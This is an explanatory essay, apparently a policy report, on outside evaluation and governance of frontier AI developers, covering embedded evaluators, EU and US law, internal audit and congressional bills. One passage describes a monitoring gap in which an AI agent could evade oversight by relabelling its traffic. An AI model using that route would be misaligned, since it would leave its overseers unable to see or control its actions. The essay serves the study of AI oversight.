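Redactions can also make a review hard to check. On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the study, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate reason, since faster competitors could be dangerous, but a company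 that cared only about profit would want the same redactions.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly mean several things. NPR reports that the conclusions still raised concern about how close companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people called for new regulation.

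METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating in both the 2025 pilot and the August review. The risk may have been low, but METR also started from an argument Anthropic had written and relied heavily on evidence Anthropic supplied, which makes a missing test hard to notice.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Most of METR's reviews have been voluntary for Anthropic. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if a significantly redacted report covers a model above the research threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report on whether a model has crossed that threshold, so they have a lot of influence over whether an outsider must check their work. METR's doubt about the July models suggests that it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

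The rules on who may do the review are stricter. The bans on financial and family ties, and the need for the Trust's approval, would make it hard for Heron's launch head to give the job to a friendly consultancy. But a reviewer with no shares and no relatives at Anthropic might still hope to work there. In nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing, the usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which inspectors may not join a company they inspected. Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators consider the same rule, though they warn that it could make recruiting harder in such a small field.

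Anthropic asks its outside reviewers for comments within 30 days, but it can make its decision before they finish. If the company sends out Heron's file on 20 May and releases the model on 1 June, a reviewer could report a serious gap on 19 June and still be on time. The company could then fix the gap or restrict access, but it could not undo anything a customer had done with Heron in the first 18 days.

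### How embedded evaluation came about

METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 showed that an evaluator working inside a company can find gaps in its monitoring. METR discovered that some of Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An AI agent could avoid this monitoring by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR also found a separate bug that left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought some of the vulnerabilities would have been far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

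METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI that summer to investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI agreed to more visits to settle questions raised by their drafts, which extended the investigation to six days. Both projects were small and ended once the work was done.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanently hosting evaluators, who would get desks, company laptops and the same permissions as its internal risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. News of the Hugging Face breach had alarmed the public by then, so the chief executives had a reason to be seen doing something, though this doesn't mean they were insincere.

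Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is weaker than the one the chief executives made. A company could probably keep it by hiring a firm to test finished models from outside. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented its own programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

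### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are better than those for METR's earlier review of the misalignment assessment, which Anthropic had the right to keep from publication.

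Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

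Evaluators badly need money and staff, and a large consultancy can probably hire faster than a small nonprofit. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it may want to stay on good terms with the companies whose models its clients buy. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic will have to show that a billion-dollar partnership meets this standard.

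### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's is the largest whose details are public. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. That is about 35 times the working time METR's one employee had at Anthropic in March. The Apollo staff will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

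METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is those researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal counts in favor of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying the company makes it an awkward choice to assess OpenAI.

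OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. That is a sensible start after the Hugging Face breach, but it leaves out most of the question in Heron's adequacy review. None of the four has announced plans to judge whether a classifier is strong enough for a public launch, or whether the Safety Advisory Group was right to recommend a launch. All four projects could therefore succeed without any outsider checking how OpenAI approves a release.

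### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors explain in their own announcements how some of these protocols work in practice.

OpenAI controls the scope of access, which depends on what each assessment needs and may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which will make refusals somewhat embarrassing for the company.

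If there is a dispute about access or redactions during Transluce's six-week pilot, Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also go to the committee directly if necessary, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted findings. OpenAI's framework doesn't give the company's own reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, any such route.

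OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable, provided that OpenAI doesn't treat past criticism of the company as a conflict. The cooling-off periods could stop an assessor from softening a report in the hope of a job at OpenAI, and from taking the company's secrets to a competitor.

The rules on publication are the most restrictive. Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms are better on one point, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both organisations can tell the public if redactions affected their conclusions.

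OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company made this one of its seven principles for outside assessors in September. Publishing an unfixed bypass would help attackers, so some delay is justified. The delay should have a fixed limit, though, or a company could suppress a finding indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

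Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about conversations with employees. Suppose an Apollo assessor worked at Heron's company under the same terms, and an engineer told her over lunch that the red team had bypassed the classifier in two days. She could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or she established it independently. If the company refused to confirm it, she could publicly report the refusal and explain how it limited her conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and mistakes, but it makes informal conversations much less useful, and they are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators in a company.

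### The dispute over access

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

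OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI had no legal obligation to invite anyone, and Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good picks but says the programme falls short of the pledge. Limits on Slack are also understandable, because its channels mix safety with personal matters and business secrets. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know that she has spoken to an assessor, particularly after OpenAI dismissed a researcher in a dispute over how he had communicated with METR.

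### How independent the evaluators are

Developers choose their own embedded evaluators. OpenAI also approves the evaluator's individual staff, at least in Transluce's case. The Gujarat trial took the choice of auditor away from the plants, which is one reason to doubt that honest evaluators alone will be enough. A developer can offer a strict evaluator less access next time instead of dismissing it.

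Transluce could face this pressure because it plans a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027 and the two have not settled the details. Its staff may be writing their first report while Transluce negotiates access for the second. They will know that OpenAI has read the draft, though this might not lead them to soften it.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. METR reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, so it could probably survive losing any one developer's cooperation. Apollo Research doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in an organisation take part in evaluating it.

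Good rules about money will not remove every source of bias. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents favored the side they worked for even when they received a flat fee. Embedded evaluators work for an outside organization, and many of them see the public as their client, which should help. But they also spend time with the people they assess, which could bias them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff between assessments or asking colleagues who have not been embedded to check the findings. Rotation takes time, because each new evaluator has to learn how the company's systems work.

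Outside evaluators have a clear advantage over internal reviewers when they disagree with the company. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold, and no one at Anthropic could punish it with a poor performance review. An employee would need much more courage to publish the same opinion.

### What good terms would look like

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Altman's pledge, proposes higher standards. Its more than 100 signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but also senior staff at Transluce and employees of METR and SecureBio, so some are asking for better terms for their own organisations. Under the letter's five conditions, evaluators should be independent, come from several organisations with different expertise, be open about their methods and terms, have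 protection from retaliation, and get the same access as a developer's most privileged employees. Protection from retaliation includes funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a narrower approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This gives their work a clear purpose. If a developer claimed that its biology classifiers screened all traffic, an evaluator could look for traffic they missed, and might have found Anthropic's contractors within days. But a developer could avoid scrutiny by claiming less, so evaluators should also be free to investigate issues that no claim covers.

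Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, ask seven questions about any scheme: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern their work, what they publish, and to whom they can escalate a concern. They recommend a permanent presence, because a developer can change its monitoring or give its models new tools soon after evaluators leave. One-off visits also let a developer invite evaluators when it expects favourable results.

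The table compares two of these proposals with Transluce's pilot at OpenAI.

| Issue | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to highly privileged employees | Equal to internal staff who do similar work | Selected models, tests and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Length | Not specified | Continuous | Six weeks |
| Payment | Never contingent on findings | Never tied to findings; no significant commercial ties | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
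| Redactions | Time-limited, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Narrow, and only for sensitive information | Any non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
| Reaching the board | Prompt and unfiltered | For serious or unresolved concerns | Possible, usually after raising the matter with OpenAI's staff |

Transluce's terms come close to the proposals on payment and access to the board but fall well short of them on publication and access to the company. A six-week pilot is bound to be modest. It will matter more whether OpenAI relaxes the limits in 2027, when it can no longer justify them by saying the idea is new.

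### Whether an evaluator can stop a release

Transluce's terms give it no power to block a release, and Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. If an embedded evaluator concluded in May that Heron's classifier was too weak, she could tell the staff, the executives and perhaps the board, but the company could still release Heron on 1 June.

She might not be able to warn the public in time either. Until the launch, only the company uses Heron, so under Transluce's terms she could not publish any results about it. This leaves the Safety and Security Committee as the only body outside management that could both hear her objection and stop the release. Anthropic has no exact equivalent. Charnock and colleagues suggest escalating serious concerns at Anthropic to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but in most cases the Trust can't halt an individual launch.

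Resident inspectors in older industries have more power than evaluators embedded at AI developers. American law forbids plants to slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present. A plant that sent its inspector home would therefore have to stop work, while an AI developer could send its evaluators home and carry on. Legal power doesn't guarantee vigilance. The bank examiners assigned to JPMorgan, for example, asked no serious questions about its new risk model. But an inspector who can stop production will get answers more easily.

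There are good reasons not to give today's evaluators a veto. There are few of them, they see only part of the evidence, they are unelected, and nobody can hold them accountable for a needless delay. A developer that had to obey its evaluators would also try harder to choose lenient ones. Some members of Congress would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

Developers could give evaluators a more limited power in the meantime. For example, Heron's company could promise not to release a model until its board had answered any serious concerns from evaluators in writing. A two-week limit on the delay would keep an evaluator from blocking the launch indefinitely. The board could still decide to go ahead, but there would be a record that the directors knew about the concerns.

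## What laws and audit standards require

Outside evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation, and each company can rewrite its rules for its own reviewers. A law could require that safeguard reviewers not report to the people who want the release. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but none quite requires this, though the EU's comes closest.

### The EU's Code of Practice

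The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, explains in detail how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show its compliance with the Act in another way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

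The chapter divides the management of risk into four roles. The table shows who might hold them at Heron's company.

| Role | Who might hold it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk committee of the board | Supervises how the company manages the risk |
| Ownership | The heads of research and product | Manage the risk and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Conducts risk assessments and monitors the owners |
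| Assurance | The head of internal audit | Tells the board whether the company's process is adequate |

The executive responsible for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. Heron's head of product therefore couldn't also be in charge of assessing its risks. If Jared Kaplan is still both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, he would not fit this role either, and Anthropic would need to appoint someone else or justify a different arrangement.

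The separation is not strictly compulsory. The Code presumes that a company following this model has allocated responsibilities properly, but a company can try to show that another structure also does so. Smaller companies need only one executive for support and monitoring, and the Code does not repeat the ban on other duties for them.

Even a company that follows the model exactly may have a reviewer with little power. The chief risk officer can own shares, and the chief executive can set her pay and dismiss her. The Code forbids a company to release an AI model until it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but does not specify who makes that determination. So if the risk officer concluded that Heron's classifier was too weak, the chief executive could still decide that the risk was acceptable.

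The Code is better on resources, since it requires management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Teams that test a model should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Some of OpenAI's outside testers have had less than a week. The Code gives no similar figure for the person who interprets the results.

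Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include giving risk staff enough independence to make an unbiased assessment, running anonymous surveys on whether people feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. These are indicators, so a company that falls short on one has not necessarily broken a rule. The protection against retaliation might not cover an employee who took her concerns to METR, which is not a public authority.

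### When the EU expects outside evaluators

The Code requires both independent outsiders and the company's own staff to test a model, with two exceptions to the requirement for outsiders. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. That company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

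An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A small firm that earns most of its income from testing models for Heron's company would probably not qualify, though a firm with many clients might. The company also can't store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

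But these outsiders only supply evidence. If they found that attackers get past Heron's classifier 7% of the time, the company would still decide whether that is too often.

The company explains that decision in a Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe how the company made the decision, and include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A company that used no outside evaluator has to explain why. The company can redact only what national security laws require from the report it sends to the Office, so officials see much more than the public does.

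The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it sends a shorter one with its reasons for proceeding. If Heron launched on 1 June, officials might not have the red team's results until the fourth week of June. The Code therefore lets a public body check the company's judgement, but usually after the release.

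The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act for these models since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. The Act also allows it to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

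The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers well. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting thought its AI safety unit should grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Without enough specialists, officials will have to rely heavily on the company's own account of its safeguards.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and how its internal governance ensures these processes are carried out. When the company releases a new model, it must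 also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

These are the right subjects, but the law only requires a description. Heron's company could probably comply by writing that its head of product reviews the safeguards, provided this was true. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Disclosure can still help, because few companies would want to publish the sentence about the head of product, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about whether the company followed its framework. The easiest way around the law is to be vague. Google, for example, attributes its decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which is true but doesn't identify the reviewer.

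SB 53 gives more protection to reviewers who speak up. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or is breaking the law. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If a reviewer shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

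That is a strong protection for Heron's reviewer. It is weaker for an engineer on the launch team who happens to hear about the bypass, because assessing risk may not be part of his job. Neither could rely on it after writing to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's quarterly update to its board therefore at least partly reflects a legal duty, though it looks like a voluntary safeguard.

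New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to SB 53, so it too relies on a published framework that describes governance and the use of third parties. The act creates an office to oversee developers within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks, so its staff should understand why a validator needs protection from the people who want a model approved, but the act doesn't require AI developers to have such a validator. The act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime or a serious danger to public safety.

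METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the European Code and secondarily on California's SB 53. That order seems sensible, because a company that met the Code's governance requirements would have little left to do to meet SB 53's, but the reverse isn't true.

### How OpenAI answers both

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how it meets European and Californian law. It kept the older Preparedness Framework, with its Safety Advisory Group, as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

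For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk because the Irish subsidiary provides OpenAI's models in the EU. Its directors could in principle refuse to offer Heron there, but a parent company can normally appoint and remove a subsidiary's directors. The framework doesn't describe who sits on the Irish board, what evidence the board receives about a particular model, or whether it sees that evidence before a launch.

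OpenAI has a more powerful body, the Safety and Security Committee, but its only role under the new framework is to receive material updates to the document. OpenAI could easily have the committee oversee systemic risk for Europe as well.

OpenAI's legal function runs the updates to the compliance document and determines which ones the company needs. The Safety Advisory Group and several executives can propose changes. Lawyers are a reasonable choice for keeping the document in line with the law, and they aren't responsible for shipping Heron. But their job is to protect the company, so they will tend to ask whether a safeguard satisfies the rule, and someone else needs to assess whether it stops an attacker.

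The Code makes independent testing the default, while OpenAI's framework states only that the company "may" seek input from external experts. OpenAI does use outside testers, so the difference may have little effect in practice, but the framework does not make clear when the company would consider itself obliged to use them.

OpenAI's public document also doesn't identify an executive who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products. It mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" but not an internal audit function. The document only summarizes what OpenAI gives to regulators, so OpenAI may have told the AI Office more.

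### Internal audit as a remedy

Nobody in Heron's story performs the role that the Code calls assurance. The Institute of Internal Auditors issues professional standards for internal auditors in this role, and the current version took effect in January 2025.

Under these standards, the head of internal audit reports directly to the board, which authorises their appointment and removal. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the function is still independent and disclose any interference with its work. An auditor who was responsible for an activity in the past 12 months is presumed too close to it to give assurance about it. For example, a safeguard engineer who worked on Heron's classifier until moving to the audit team in April could not audit the classifier in May.

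If the head of audit concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation is willing to bear, and can't resolve the matter with management, the head of audit must tell the board. This rule would be particularly useful at an AI developer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such duty.

The standards bind only auditors who claim to follow them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should set up internal audit voluntarily. He reasoned that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone noticing, that frontier risks are hard to assess, and that developers did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. A team that reports to the board could find where the company's controls were failing before an accident happened.

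The obvious objection is that an auditor who has spent twenty years checking expense claims and purchasing controls can't judge whether a classifier will stop a determined virologist. Schuett concedes that the benefits of auditing depend on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices.

I think the objection is right about judging safeguards but mostly wrong about auditing the review. Suppose an auditor picks the Heron release and asks for the file. Without a doctorate in biology, she can check whether the reviewer received the red team's second report before he made his recommendation, whether anyone ran more tests than they reported, and who changed the pass mark. She can also ask for a list of everywhere Heron is in use and compare it with where the classifier is running.

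She would need help with other questions, such as whether the tests resembled a real attack. A company can hire specialists or bring in an outside firm for part of the work. Gomez and colleagues treat this choice as one of four main decisions in setting up an audit function, along with what it covers, how much technical information it can see, and how often it reports. Outsiders add independence, but each one could also leak the company's secrets.

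Schuett also warns that audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. Capture seems the more serious problem. A head of audit who hopes to become chief financial officer has a reason to keep the chief executive happy, whoever they report to. Reporting to the board also achieves little if the chief executive dominates it.

There is little evidence that developers have taken the advice. Microsoft is an exception, but it doesn't publish its internal auditors' findings. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, which could matter for developers that plan to go public. However, the internal audit team could work only on financial controls and never review safeguards.

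### The White House accord

The best sign of change is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read both the internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord isn't legally binding, though its text allows for the steps to be made law later.

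In December the companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

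Auditors need standards against which to compare a company's conduct, but these auditors could be in place a month before the standards, which each company will write for itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire the auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did. Still, if the board committees read the auditors' reports directly, that would be a considerable improvement on hearing about safeguards only from the chief executive.

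### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ on who would judge whether a model is safe enough.

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of that judgement with the developer. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would evaluate models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards for models to meet. The government could block a dangerous model. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version in July with independent audits and uniform national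 rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so Heron could not go on sale on 1 June just because the chief executive was satisfied. Independent verification organisations would again do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside the companies.

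Both bills therefore depend on how independent the verifiers are. To protect that independence, the regulator could assign verifiers to developers and re-check some of their results, as in Gujarat.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is the only one of the three in which neither the testers nor the final judge would depend on a developer for their income. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill is still a discussion draft.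 The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to start, long enough for a developer to release several more models.

A government evaluator can also have a boss who wants a particular answer. The Commerce Department has a centre that works on AI safety, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A president may want Heron released quickly to deliver an AI boom promised to voters, or held back out of dislike for its maker. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX failed even though the regulator's own staff were separate from the company. Congress could partly protect the evaluators by fixing their leader's term and letting them publish their findings, including any that the Commerce Secretary overruled.
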